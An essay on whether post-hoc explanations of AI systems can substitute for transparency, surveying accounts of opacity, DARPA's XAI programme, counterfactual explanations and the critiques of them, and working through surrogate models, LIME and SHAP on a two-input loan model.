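# Explainable AI as a Substitute for Transparency

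## What makes an AI system opaque or transparent

Explainable AI is a field of computer science that develops ways to give people reasons for what an AI system does. Banks, hospitals and courts use AI systems to score loan applicants, suggest diagnoses and estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and often nobody can work out from the system itself why it produced a particular result. One response is to make the system transparent, by disclosing it or by building it in a form that people can follow. Another is to leave the system as it is and attach an explanation, on the theory that a good explanation serves the same purposes as transparency. Whether that theory holds depends on what people lack when a system is opaque to them, and writers use "opaque" to mean several different things.

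### What training produces

In ordinary software, a programmer decides on a rule and writes it in code. In machine learning, the programmer writes a procedure for finding a rule and runs it on a large set of examples, such as past loan applications with a record of who repaid, or labelled photographs. The procedure produces a function that takes a new input and returns a prediction. Researchers often call this learned function "the model", as *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out. Someone could therefore be ignorant of at least two algorithms: the learning algorithm, which people wrote, and the learned one, which nobody wrote directly. The philosopher Kathleen Creel also draws this distinction in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020).

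A neural network is a learned function made of many small units, loosely called neurons. The perceptron, which dates from 1958, shows how one unit works. It multiplies each input x by a number called a weight, w, adds up the products, and compares the sum with a threshold θ:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, and 0 otherwise.

A unit with two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 switches on only when both inputs are 1, because only then does their sum exceed 1.5. Anyone who sees the two weights and the threshold can work out this rule. Modern networks stack their units in layers, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs, and training adjusts the weights until the final outputs are close to the right ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that current systems have billions of weights and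 calls the result "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

Someone who has all the weights of a modest network can work through every multiplication for a photograph and reach the same label as the machine. But as Creel argues, this calculation does not show why the network got the photograph right, how much each neuron contributed, or why another network might sort the same photographs differently. The two-input unit had a rule that fits in half a sentence, but for a large network nobody may have anything shorter than the calculation itself. The network's internal values do not help much either, because it builds its own intermediate features from the data, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes that these may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field. A credit officer who looks for "income" among the neurons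 may find nothing that corresponds to it. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2016) make the general point about public accountability that people sometimes treat being able to see a system as the same as being able to know how it works and govern it.

### Opaque to whom

Philosophers most often cite the definition of opacity in Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque relative to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes that knowledge impossible. Humphreys was thinking of computer simulations, which run through steps so fast and so complex that no person or group can reproduce them in practice. Creel replies that the obstacle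 is length rather than speed. A programmer can read the log afterwards, but checking some programs line by line would take more than a lifetime.

On this definition, a thing is always opaque to a particular person, and which elements count as relevant depends on who that person is. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a step that another finds trivial. Hajo Greif adds, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, that people also want different things from a system, and that often no common standard settles what they need to recognise. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) gives an example of two people examining the same language model. An engineer can read its log-probabilities, the raw numbers that record how likely the model rated each piece of text, but those numbers are useless to a compliance officer who has to certify whether the model fabricates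 medical claims.

The word "all" makes the definition very strict. It makes a pocket calculator opaque to nearly everyone who owns one, though few owners see this as a problem. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Vincent Müller (2025) prefers an amended version by Durán and Formanek, on which a process is opaque to people who cannot access and survey all the steps of its *justification*. He says we ask for a degree of justification that rises with the stakes. This matters for explainable AI because a short explanation could not replace knowledge of every step, but it could conceivably give people enough justification for the decision at hand.

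Ramón Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limits of the person trying to understand them. This argument has some merit, because a network's size is a fact about the network. But the ignorance that size can cause is still a particular person's ignorance, and an explanation also has to be understood by a particular reader. It is therefore more useful here to define opacity relative to a person.

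Why, then, does a given person not know? Later writers keep returning to an answer that Jenna Burrell gave in 2016, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) and *Data over dialogue* (2025) both summarise. She traced opacity to three sources:

- Secrecy: a company or a state withholds the workings of the system on purpose.
- Lack of technical training: reading and writing code is a specialist skill, and most people affected by a system do not have it.
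- Mismatch: machine learning optimises over a very large number of dimensions at once, which does not fit what Burrell calls "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation".

People use "black box" both for systems that are secret and for systems that are too complex to follow, which causes confusion because the remedies have little in common. Disclosure ends secrecy. It might be all that is needed for COMPAS, the reoffending score used in US courts. According to Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, its documentation indicates that it is secret rather than too complex to follow. Education or a competent friend can make up for a lack of training. Neither disclosure nor education does much about complexity, because experts struggle with it too. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026)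 describes people who are competent in principle to understand a model but in practice cannot get through all its nodes and connections. Developers may also retrain a system within weeks or months, so that a new version replaces the old one before anybody has finished reviewing it.

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* holds that a system able to explain its decisions can address both the lack of training and the mismatch. This is plausible for the lack of training, because somebody understands the system and can explain it to people without that training. With the mismatch, nobody may understand the system, so the explanation would have to come from some procedure instead. Much of the dispute over explainable AI is about what such a procedure can achieve.

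Müller classifies opacity by who lacks an explanation and whether anyone could obtain one. In *shallow opacity*, a bank customer is told only that the system has decided, although the bank could find out the reasons if it wished. This is a matter of power and can arise with any software. In *standard opacity*, the usual black box, even the experts who trained the network cannot explain its output. *Deep opacity* is opacity that no expert could remove even with the best efforts, and Müller's argument for it concerns data more than models. Suppose a hospital wants to publish anonymous records and a patient asks whether anyone could ever identify her from them. Analysts can establish what a given method extracts from the records, but not what a future method would extract or what combining them with another dataset would reveal. Researchers have de-anonymised many databases that their owners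 thought were safe to release.

The border between standard and deep opacity is not entirely clear, because Müller also describes standard opacity as a limit on what experts *can* know, even after research. His conclusion distinguishes them better by tracing standard opacity to the method of processing and deep opacity to the information in the data. On this reading, deep opacity is a separate problem rather than a more severe form of the black box problem. Even a good explanation of why the bank refused a loan does not tell the applicant what others may one day infer from her file.

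### The rule, the code and the run

Burrell and Müller focus on who lacks knowledge and why, while Creel asks what the missing knowledge is about. She sets aside secrecy and lack of training and considers only what skilled builders and users of a system still don't know.

People may not know an AI system's algorithm, the general rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. Creel calls knowledge of these rules functional transparency, and climate models can lack it even though people wrote every line of their code. Modellers join sub-models of the atmosphere, the oceans, the ice and the vegetation, and to get the combined model running they add "kludges", local fixes with no theoretical reason behind them. A kludge makes something broken work without improving how the model represents, say, clouds. After enough kludges, the program may no longer carry out the algorithm in the model's description.

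Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, did the same calculation with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. Comparing the results exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about, even though the scientists knew what the packages were supposed to compute. Such errors are easy to miss because the program still accepts the data and returns a number that looks normal.

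A program can also go wrong on a particular occasion. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened during that run, including what happened in the hardware and the data. For example, cosmic rays strike the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and flip bits, turning a stored 0 into a 1, which corrupts the measurements. Nobody could discover this by studying the algorithm or the code. Some faults in data can't be found that way either. A risk score that relies on prior arrests reproduces any racial skew in who gets arrested, and an auditor has to know how the police collected the data to detect that skew.

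Creel claims that each kind of transparency can exist without the others. Knowing an algorithm does not reveal the code, since many different programs can implement the same algorithm. Neural networks seem to show the reverse, because a person can trace the code through every neuron and still not know the learned rule. But this example does not fit well with Creel's own definition of structural transparency, which requires understanding how the code brings about the result as well as reading it. Someone who understood that about a network would seem to know its rule too. Complete independence is therefore probably too strong a claim, but gaining one kind of knowledge still does not guarantee another, which is enough to cause problems in practice. A company can publish its source code, and a regulator can obtain the full log of one decision, and both may still not know the rule.

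Different people also need different kinds of transparency. Creel remarks that a step-by-step trace of a diagnostic system would be useless to a doctor, while the engineers who maintain the system could use it to find certain faults. People can also be unsatisfied with a rule they can see. Her example is a 1978 model by the economist Ray Fair, which suggests that voters re-elect the party in power when the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust and anyone can follow the rule, but critics wanted to know why the correlation holds. That is a question about voters, and even full access to the model would not answer it.

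### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

A developer who wants people to understand a model's decisions can restrict the model before training it, for instance to a short list of rules or a table of points. This produces an interpretable model, whose actual computation people can follow. Alternatively, the developer can train whatever model predicts best and then use a separate procedure to generate a post-hoc explanation of its outputs. If a bank turns down an applicant using a points table, she can add the points for her income, subtract those for each missed payment, and reproduce the calculation that decided her application. With a post-hoc explanation, she might instead be told that missed payments counted most against her, but because a separate procedure produced that statement, it could be wrong about how the model reached its decision.

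Interpretability comes in degrees. Zachary Lipton's test, which Creel discusses, is whether a person, given the input and the model's parameters, can work through every calculation in reasonable time. A points table would pass with eight lines but fail with eight thousand. Creel objects that following one case does not amount to understanding the model, since that case might be the easiest path through it. She does credit LIME, a post-hoc method, with limited functional transparency about the single decision it explains.

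The vocabulary in the literature is inconsistent. Doboszewski and Elder follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who uses "interpretable" for models that people can understand from the start and "explainable" for black boxes with an explanation added. They warn that Watson, whom they also rely on, writes "interpretable" where his arguments concern post-hoc explanations, and that usage in physics does not clearly match theirs either. *LLM-FACETS* says that people frequently conflate transparency with explainability or interpretability. When a vendor or researcher calls a system interpretable, the word may apply to the model or to something added to it later, so it is worth checking which.

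## The argument for explaining a system instead of opening it

The case for using explanations as a substitute for transparency rests on three premises:

1. People want transparency for its uses. It helps them find errors, contest decisions, judge how far to trust a system and hold someone responsible.
2. Full disclosure of a system's workings is often impossible, useless to the person who receives it, or unwelcome to the company that owns the system.
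3. An explanation can serve the same uses without that disclosure.

If all three are true, an explanation can stand in for transparency. This may mean only that some explanation could help somebody contest some decision, which is hard to deny. A bank that gives its customers explanations but keeps its model closed needs the stronger claim that the explanations it actually gives serve those customers' purposes. Supporters have defended the weaker claim more successfully.

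### What people want transparency for

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, collects the usual reasons for wanting transparency, most of them practical. People can better judge an algorithm's reliability and fairness when they understand why it produced its results, and developers can probably improve it more easily. When nobody can identify where a decision went wrong, the person affected has trouble challenging it, and whoever is responsible is less likely to be held accountable. Grote takes a similarly practical view of medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He thinks opacity is a problem there insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model generalises to new settings or to help clinicians make good decisions with it.

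Some people go further and hold that anyone subject to an automated decision has a right to know the reason for it, even if she can't act on it. A true explanation could satisfy that right, because a right to know why the bank refused a loan doesn't include a right to see the bank's source code.

Vaassen builds that proviso into his definition of transparency: a system is transparent to a person to the extent that she is in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Roughly, one thing causally explains another if the second changes when we change the first and leave other causes alone. Grasping such an explanation doesn't require knowledge of the mechanism, so someone can understand that turning a knob makes a radio louder without knowing anything about the circuit. By this definition, a false explanation of a loan decision would give the applicant no transparency, but a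 good one would, so calling it a substitute would be misleading.

### Obstacles to disclosure

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the best-known statement of the obstacles in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a paper on European data protection law. Besides the legal difficulties, they see a technical problem and a commercial one. The technical problem is that even small neural networks are complex. The one they built to predict law students' grades from three inputs had two layers of 20 neurons and hundreds of interacting weights. The commercial problem is that companies have reasons to keep their algorithms secret, because disclosure could give away trade secrets, expose other people's data, or let applicants game the system.

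These obstacles are real, but some support the argument better than others. Complexity is a good reason to look for an alternative, because disclosing a model that is too complex to follow does little to help people understand it. A company's reluctance shows that disclosure has drawbacks for the company, but it isn't evidence that an explanation would serve the customer equally well. The worry about gaming even counts against explanations, since an applicant who learns from an explanation what to change also learns what to fake. And a disclosure that is useless to the applicant may be quite useful to an auditor or a court acting on her behalf.

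Complexity is also partly a choice. A developer who could have built an interpretable model with much the same accuracy cannot claim that disclosure is impossible. How often developers have that option is an empirical question, and in 2016 the largest public programme in the field started by assuming a trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

### DARPA's programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2015, called for proposals in August 2016 and began research the next year. The programme's manager, David Gunning, presented the plan to prospective bidders in a set of slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), which are a clear example of reasoning from uses. The programme was for an end user who depends on a system's decisions, such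 as an analyst sifting video for items of interest or an operator sending autonomous vehicles on missions. That user needs to know why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it and how to correct it. The programme aimed to answer these questions by explaining individual decisions and by conveying the system's general strengths and weaknesses and how it would behave in future. The slides also list conveying how to correct the system's mistakes, but qualify this aim with a bracketed "perhaps".

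Gunning proposed three technical strategies. Teams could modify deep neural networks to learn explainable features, develop interpretable models that performed better, or use "model induction", which treats any model as a black box and infers an explainable model from its behaviour. Only model induction clearly explains a system instead of opening it, so the programme's results bear on more than the substitution argument. A chart of prediction accuracy against explainability put deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end, though the slide marks its explainability scale as "notional".

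Most of the planned measures of a good explanation were measures of the user. Evaluators would ask whether users found the explanation clear and useful, whether they could predict what the system would do, whether they performed their task better, and whether they trusted the system appropriately. Identifying and correcting errors counted as "extra credit". A fluent but false explanation could get excellent ratings for clarity, but it would be less likely to pass the prediction test, because users with a wrong idea of the system should eventually make wrong predictions about it.

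Eleven teams in DARPA's programme developed explainable systems, and a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation. About 12,700 people took part in user studies, 1,900 of them under a researcher's guidance. In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reviewed the programme's successes and failures. They had managed and evaluated it themselves, so their reservations are more telling than their praise. They credit the programme with stimulating research and report evidence that explainability improved performance in some cases, contrary to the programme's starting assumption. They also conclude that there is no universal solution because different users need different explanations, much as a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. Measuring whether an explanation works remained a challenge. The psychologists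 described how explanation works but could not produce the computational model DARPA had asked for, which Gunning and colleagues call "a bridge too far".

Matt Turek, who took over the programme in 2019, reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that did not. The explanations did not always improve users' performance. They were useful only when the task was hard enough, they helped more when the system was wrong, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Turek cites an evaluation report from May 2019, so these findings may not reflect the later studies.

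Individual projects also had mixed results. A study with radiologists used examples to explain how an algorithm had classified scans for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Afterwards the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself, which suggests that they had learned something about the algorithm. Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021), in *Explaining autonomous drones*, found that explanations given after a decision only slightly helped users learn to work out for themselves which drone suited a mission. Explanations given before the decision looked more promising. *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium* reports limited benefits from showing people a fixed explanation next to an answer, for instance when teaching them to identify birds, while many other teams got better results by letting users interact with explanations.

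Explanations can serve some of the purposes of transparency for some users on some tasks. People's preference for explained systems is weak evidence that explanations can do more than this, because people might like explanations that do not help them.

### Explaining a decision from the outside

Whereas DARPA's user works with the system, Wachter and colleagues are concerned with the person affected by its decision, who may never see the system. They want explanations to help this person act, with three aims: to understand why the decision was reached, to have grounds for contesting it, and to know what would have to change for a better result next time. They argue that none of these aims depends on explaining the system's internal logic.

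They propose a counterfactual explanation. The bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000 and that with £45,000 she would have got it. The general form is that the system returned a score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the alternative values differ as little as possible from the actual ones. Most explanations in machine learning are meant to convey the state or logic of the algorithm, or a simplified approximation of it, whereas this one describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, so she can use it without knowing how the algorithm works.

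The idea comes from the philosophy of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not believe it were it false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this test to explain beliefs in general. On their version, a fact helps explain a belief if the person would stop holding the belief were the fact false, even if the fact is a bad reason for it. Their example is a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. The birthday explains the trust, although it has nothing to do with whether the Capricorn is trustworthy. Similarly, a counterfactual can correctly describe a bank's model even if the model has picked up a foolish pattern, and it could expose that pattern.

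This is the strongest support for the third premise, because the statement can be true without disclosing anything else about the model. Anyone with access to the model can enter the altered application and see whether the answer changes. But counterfactuals do not serve all the aims equally well. The advice about what to change holds for the current model, and retraining may make the advice worthless. A counterfactual may also involve a change the applicant cannot make, even though other changes would have worked, so Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several. Assuming that everything else stays constant can be unrealistic too. Someone who raises her income by half has probably changed jobs, and the model may count a short time in the job against her.

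Contesting a decision as discriminatory is harder still. If the smallest change that alters the result includes the applicant's race, then the decision depended on her race. If her race stays the same, she still can't tell whether it mattered, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends. In the law school example, the counterfactuals changed race for black students but not for white students, although the same model scored them all. A white student who saw only her own explanation would have had no reason to suspect that race mattered. Wachter and colleagues accept that statistical analysis of many decisions is probably a better way to uncover systematic bias than explanations of individual ones.

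### Explanation as conversation

A counterfactual still makes a claim about the model, which is either right or wrong. The sociologist Elena Esposito ties explanations even less closely to the model. *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (Esposito, 2023) starts from Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication, which holds that thoughts do not pass from speaker to listener. Instead, the listener builds her own understanding from what the speaker provides. People can therefore communicate even though they are, in this sense, always opaque to one another.

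People ask for an explanation when communication falters. The explanation is another piece of communication, which Luhmann called a reformulation "with the added benefit of better connectivity", meaning that the listener can now carry on from it. It doesn't have to reveal what went on in the speaker's mind. Esposito says an explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or elaborate. People decide first and explain afterwards, through a different process, and she thinks machines can do the same. The information in a machine's explanation can differ from the information the machine used, and usually will. An explanation therefore doesn't have to disclose anything about how the machine works, and because it comes after the decision, it doesn't require making the machine less capable.

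This does describe much of what happens when people ask each other for reasons, but it leaves a serious gap in the substitution argument, because false explanations keep conversations going as well as true ones do. Suppose the bank's model marked an applicant down for her postcode, but the explanation she gets is about missed payments. She can respond, object and elaborate, and might even prove that she never missed a payment, without addressing the actual reason for the decision.

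Esposito wants explanations to keep the conversation going, but also to give users a form of control over what the machine has done and let them contest it. Control requires a reliable connection between the explanation and what the machine will do, which Luhmann's theory does not supply. She also concedes that people may not use the machine's results well even after a successful explanation, so the explanation may not have served the purposes for which they wanted transparency.

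### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

Esposito thinks the demand for transparency applies a double standard, since we accept reasons from people without inspecting their brains. John Zerilli and colleagues made the case at length in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). As Vaassen summarises the argument, the workings of judges and committees are as complex and mysterious as those of any algorithm. When a hiring committee reports that a candidate's references were unconvincing, nobody asks how the members' brains reached that judgment. According to the argument, a similar explanation ought to be enough for a machine's decision too.

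Psychologists have found that the reasons people give for their choices are often wrong. In one experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. If people invent reasons after the fact, it seems unfair to reject a machine's explanation because a separate procedure made it up afterwards. Zerilli later proposed that a machine's explanations should predict its decisions at least as well as human explanations predict human decisions.

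In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters replies that this comparison leaves out what people do after giving a reason. Someone who gives a reason for a decision commits herself to thinking and acting accordingly. If a recruiter turns down one applicant for lack of experience and then hires another who has even less, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. Because she knows this, she tends to make later decisions that fit the reason she gave. The reason can therefore guide her later decisions even if it played no part in the first. The experiments with swapped choices offer some evidence for this. When participants later chose between the same two faces again, they kept picking the one they had defended by mistake. In another study, experimenters misled people about their own answers to a policy question, and those people still held the new view a week later, especially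 if they had given reasons for it.

An ordinary post-hoc explanation has no such effect on the model. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity and an explanation method that reports age, which is correlated with ethnicity. The explanation is false and will remain so until a programmer notices. He thinks this makes explanations in the style of human reasons risky. People have learned to trust those who give reasons because they reasonably assume that the person will try to live up to them, and they may trust a machine in the same way even though the assumption doesn't apply to it.

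Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of machines, and the evidence would not support much more. It concerns preferences about faces and policies, which are very different from sentencing or diagnosis. He knows of no study that directly compares how well human and AI explanations predict decisions. Self-regulation also affects only later decisions, so it doesn't help an applicant whom the recruiter has already rejected for a reason other than the one given, and a person who commits herself to a bad rationalisation may become consistently wrong.

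The contrast with machines is also less sharp than he makes it. Some of DARPA's teams built systems in which explanations feed back into decisions. *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium* describes a system that lets users edit an explanation and then acts on the edits. Turek describes a technique called "guided zoom", which compares the evidence behind an image classification with the evidence from training and can correct the initial answer. It raised accuracy on pictures of birds from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent. But these systems needed special design, and Peters's objection still applies to the usual arrangement, in which the explanation is added to a model that would work the same without it.

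The double-standard argument shows that it is unreasonable to demand a full account of the mechanism, since neither humans nor machines could give one, but not that any explanation of the human kind will do. A hiring committee's reasons are useful partly because somebody can question its members and hold them to what they said. Such reasons may also describe nothing in the machine. Vaassen points out that human explanations refer to beliefs and aims, and many philosophers doubt that current algorithms have any.

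### Serving the uses directly

Maya Krishnan uses the first premise to object to the rest of the argument. In her paper, which Pedeferri (2021) summarizes in *Against Interpretability*, she agrees that people want interpretability and transparency as a means to other things, such as fairness and trustworthy systems. If so, she argues, we should pursue those things by whatever means work best, and there is no reason to assume that explanations are the best means. For example, a regulator worried about bias can compare outcomes across groups, and a hospital worried about errors can test the model on its own patients or have a second system check the answers.

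Krishnan also doubts that the term "interpretable" is clear enough to be a requirement. It might mean that people understand the prediction, the inner workings behind it, or what justifies it, and someone can understand one of these without the others. An account of which pathways an input activated in a neural network describes what caused the output, but may give no justification for it. She compares this to asking a person why she gave an answer and being told how her neurons fired. A post-hoc explanation can fail in the opposite way, by sounding like a justification while having little to do with the cause.

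Krishnan's objection considerably weakens the substitution argument. Once its supporters say that only the uses matter, they have to show that explanations serve those uses better than the alternatives, not just better than disclosure. For detecting bias, even Wachter and colleagues favour statistics over individual explanations. But Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability, and her direct methods seem unable to serve at least one of the uses.

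Vaassen imagines that every application for a government job goes through GOV-1, an algorithm that works from a questionnaire and is the most reliable system there is for choosing candidates. Even if GOV-1 is also fair, trusted, and double-checked by a second system, an applicant who doesn't know what its choices depend on can't tell which degree to take or which skills to work on, so she can't shape her life around her goals. No amount of testing would give her that information, but an explanation would, and she wouldn't need to see GOV-1's code. However, she would spend years acting on the explanation, and if it were wrong about what GOV-1 responds to, she would have been better off without it.

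## How explanations are computed after the fact

*A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) describes post-hoc explanation methods as working on a model's output and creating a simplified model of how that output relates to the input features. The well-known methods LIME and SHAP fit this description, and saliency maps fit it more loosely. A counterfactual search does not, because it looks for a different input and builds no model. The methods also explain different things about a model, which is easiest to see with one small enough to work through by hand.

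### A loan model with two inputs

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan (output 1) only if the applicant has a steady income (a = 1, otherwise 0) and a clean credit record (b = 1, otherwise 0). This model is simple enough to understand without help, so anyone can compare an explanation of it with the actual rule.

One way to explain the bank's model is to fit a surrogate model. An analyst runs the bank's model on all four possible applicants and fits a linear formula, a constant plus a weight for each input, to the outputs. If all four cases count equally and the fit minimizes the sum of squared errors, the formula is −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b.

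| Steady income (a) | Clean record (b) | Model's output | Surrogate's score | Surrogate's decision (cut-off 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | approve |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the surrogate reproduces every decision, but its score is off by 0.25 in every case and rises with steady income even when the record is bad. In the bank's model, steady income makes no difference unless the record is clean, so an applicant with a bad record who read the surrogate's formula might wrongly think that a steady job would bring her closer to a loan.

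A better choice of weights would not fix this. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that when features are independent, the best additive summary of a model is the sum of each feature's average effect. The loan surrogate is that summary if the four kinds of applicant are equally common. It captures two thirds of the variance in the model's output. The other third comes from the interaction between the inputs. The effect of income depends on the record, and no sum of separate contributions can express that.

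### LIME: a linear model near one case

A surrogate for a whole model has to fit cases that have little to do with the person asking. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting one around a single case instead, since a complicated function can be nearly straight close to one point even if it bends a great deal elsewhere. They called the method LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It has four steps:

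1. *Perturb.* Describe the case in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image, even if the model itself uses other features. Then make many variants by removing words or greying out patches at random.
2. *Query.* Run the model on each variant and record the output.
3. *Weight by nearness.* Give each variant z of the original case x the weight exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a measure of distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
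4. *Fit a sparse linear model.* Choose a small number of parts, at most K, and find the coefficients that minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between the linear model's outputs and the original model's.

The coefficients are the explanation. They show which parts of this input push the output up or down, as long as the input changes only slightly. Since the procedure needs only inputs and outputs, it works on any model. Ribeiro and colleagues report that explaining one prediction of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees (here 1,000), took under three seconds on a laptop with 5,000 variants of the input. Explaining a prediction by Google's Inception network, an image classifier, took about ten minutes.

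The loan surrogate gave all four cases equal weight, whereas real LIME weights them by nearness to the case being explained. Suppose that case is the approved applicant (1, 1), and each change to her application halves a case's weight. Her own case then has weight 1, the two cases with one change have weight ½, and the case with two changes has weight ¼. The best-fitting formula becomes approximately −0.44 + 0.67a + 0.67b. Her score rises from 0.75 to 0.89, closer to the model's output of 1, but the score for the applicant with neither advantage falls to −0.44, further from the model's output of 0.

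The credit assigned to steady income has therefore risen from 0.5 to 0.67 without any change in the bank's model. As the neighbourhood narrows further, both coefficients approach 1. Those values are accurate in one sense, because this applicant would lose the whole loan by losing either advantage. But the analyst chooses the width of the neighbourhood, and the loan model alone doesn't determine which width is right.

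With a less regular function, the choice can reverse the direction of an effect. Wachter and colleagues drew straight-line approximations to a wavy curve at a single point, changing only the range of inputs that each line had to fit. Some lines rose while others fell. They compare this to giving a driver directions north, when the best answer depends on how far she is going. The lines were also unreliable for deciding how to change the input. The line fitted most closely around the point gave a score of −10 for an input of −2.5, but the actual score was 91.5.

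Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. First, some patterns don't correspond to any of the parts that LIME removes. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", for example, no single patch of the picture is responsible. Second, a model may be so nonlinear, even near the case being explained, that no linear explanation is faithful. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the variants and showing the user the result.

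"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also tested whether the method could reveal a bad model. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing which patches LIME had highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some of this change may have come from seeing the same pictures twice, first without explanations and then with them. Still, the large shift suggests that a local approximation can expose a crude pattern that a model has learned.

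### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's user has to choose a distance, a width and a limit on the number of parts. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted attributions that follow from stated principles, which they took from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. In a feature attribution, the features are the players, and the proceeds are the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline.

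To find a feature's share, imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time and noting how much the output changes when this feature's turn comes. The change may depend on which features came before it, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ], summed over every set S of features that does not include i.

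Here F is the set of all features, |F| is their number, and f(S) is the model's output given only the features in S. The first bracket is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in output from adding feature i to S.

One possible baseline for the approved applicant is someone with unsteady income and a bad record, (0, 0). Changing income first leaves the output at 0, and changing the record then raises it to 1. In the reverse order, the record adds 0 and income adds 1. Each feature's Shapley value is the average of its contributions in the two orders, which is 0.5. These values divide the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's output among the features, so they depend on the baseline as well as on the applicant.

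The two shares add up to the whole gap, but they do not reveal the rule. A different bank might give half a point each for steady income and a clean record, with no interaction between them. The Shapley values for the same applicant would again be 0.5 and 0.5. If she lost her steady income, the second bank would halve her score, while the first would refuse her the loan.

The mathematical case for Shapley values is that they are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the baseline output and the attributions add up to the model's actual output. *Missingness* means that a feature absent from the input gets no credit. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee these properties.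 In the weighted loan example, its formula gives the applicant 0.89 instead of 1, which violates local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee call LIME's settings heuristic and say they can lead to unintuitive results.

The theorem is a good reason to prefer Shapley values for someone who wants an additive explanation with these properties. It does not show that an additive explanation meets an applicant's needs.

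Lundberg and Lee's version, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), has to deal with two practical problems. First, the number of possible sets doubles with every feature, so a model with 30 features has more than a billion. Second, most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing. SHAP therefore defines f(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S, and starts from the average output when no feature is known. A common shortcut for estimating these averages is to fill in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones. The model may then have to score unrealistic combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment.

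Kernel SHAP uses LIME's procedure but derives the weights from Shapley value theory. With M features, a variant that keeps k of them gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the linear model to match the baseline and the actual case exactly. In the loan example, the constant must therefore be 0 and the two coefficients must add up to 1. The two remaining variants have equal weight and an output of 0, so the closest fit again gives each feature 0.5.

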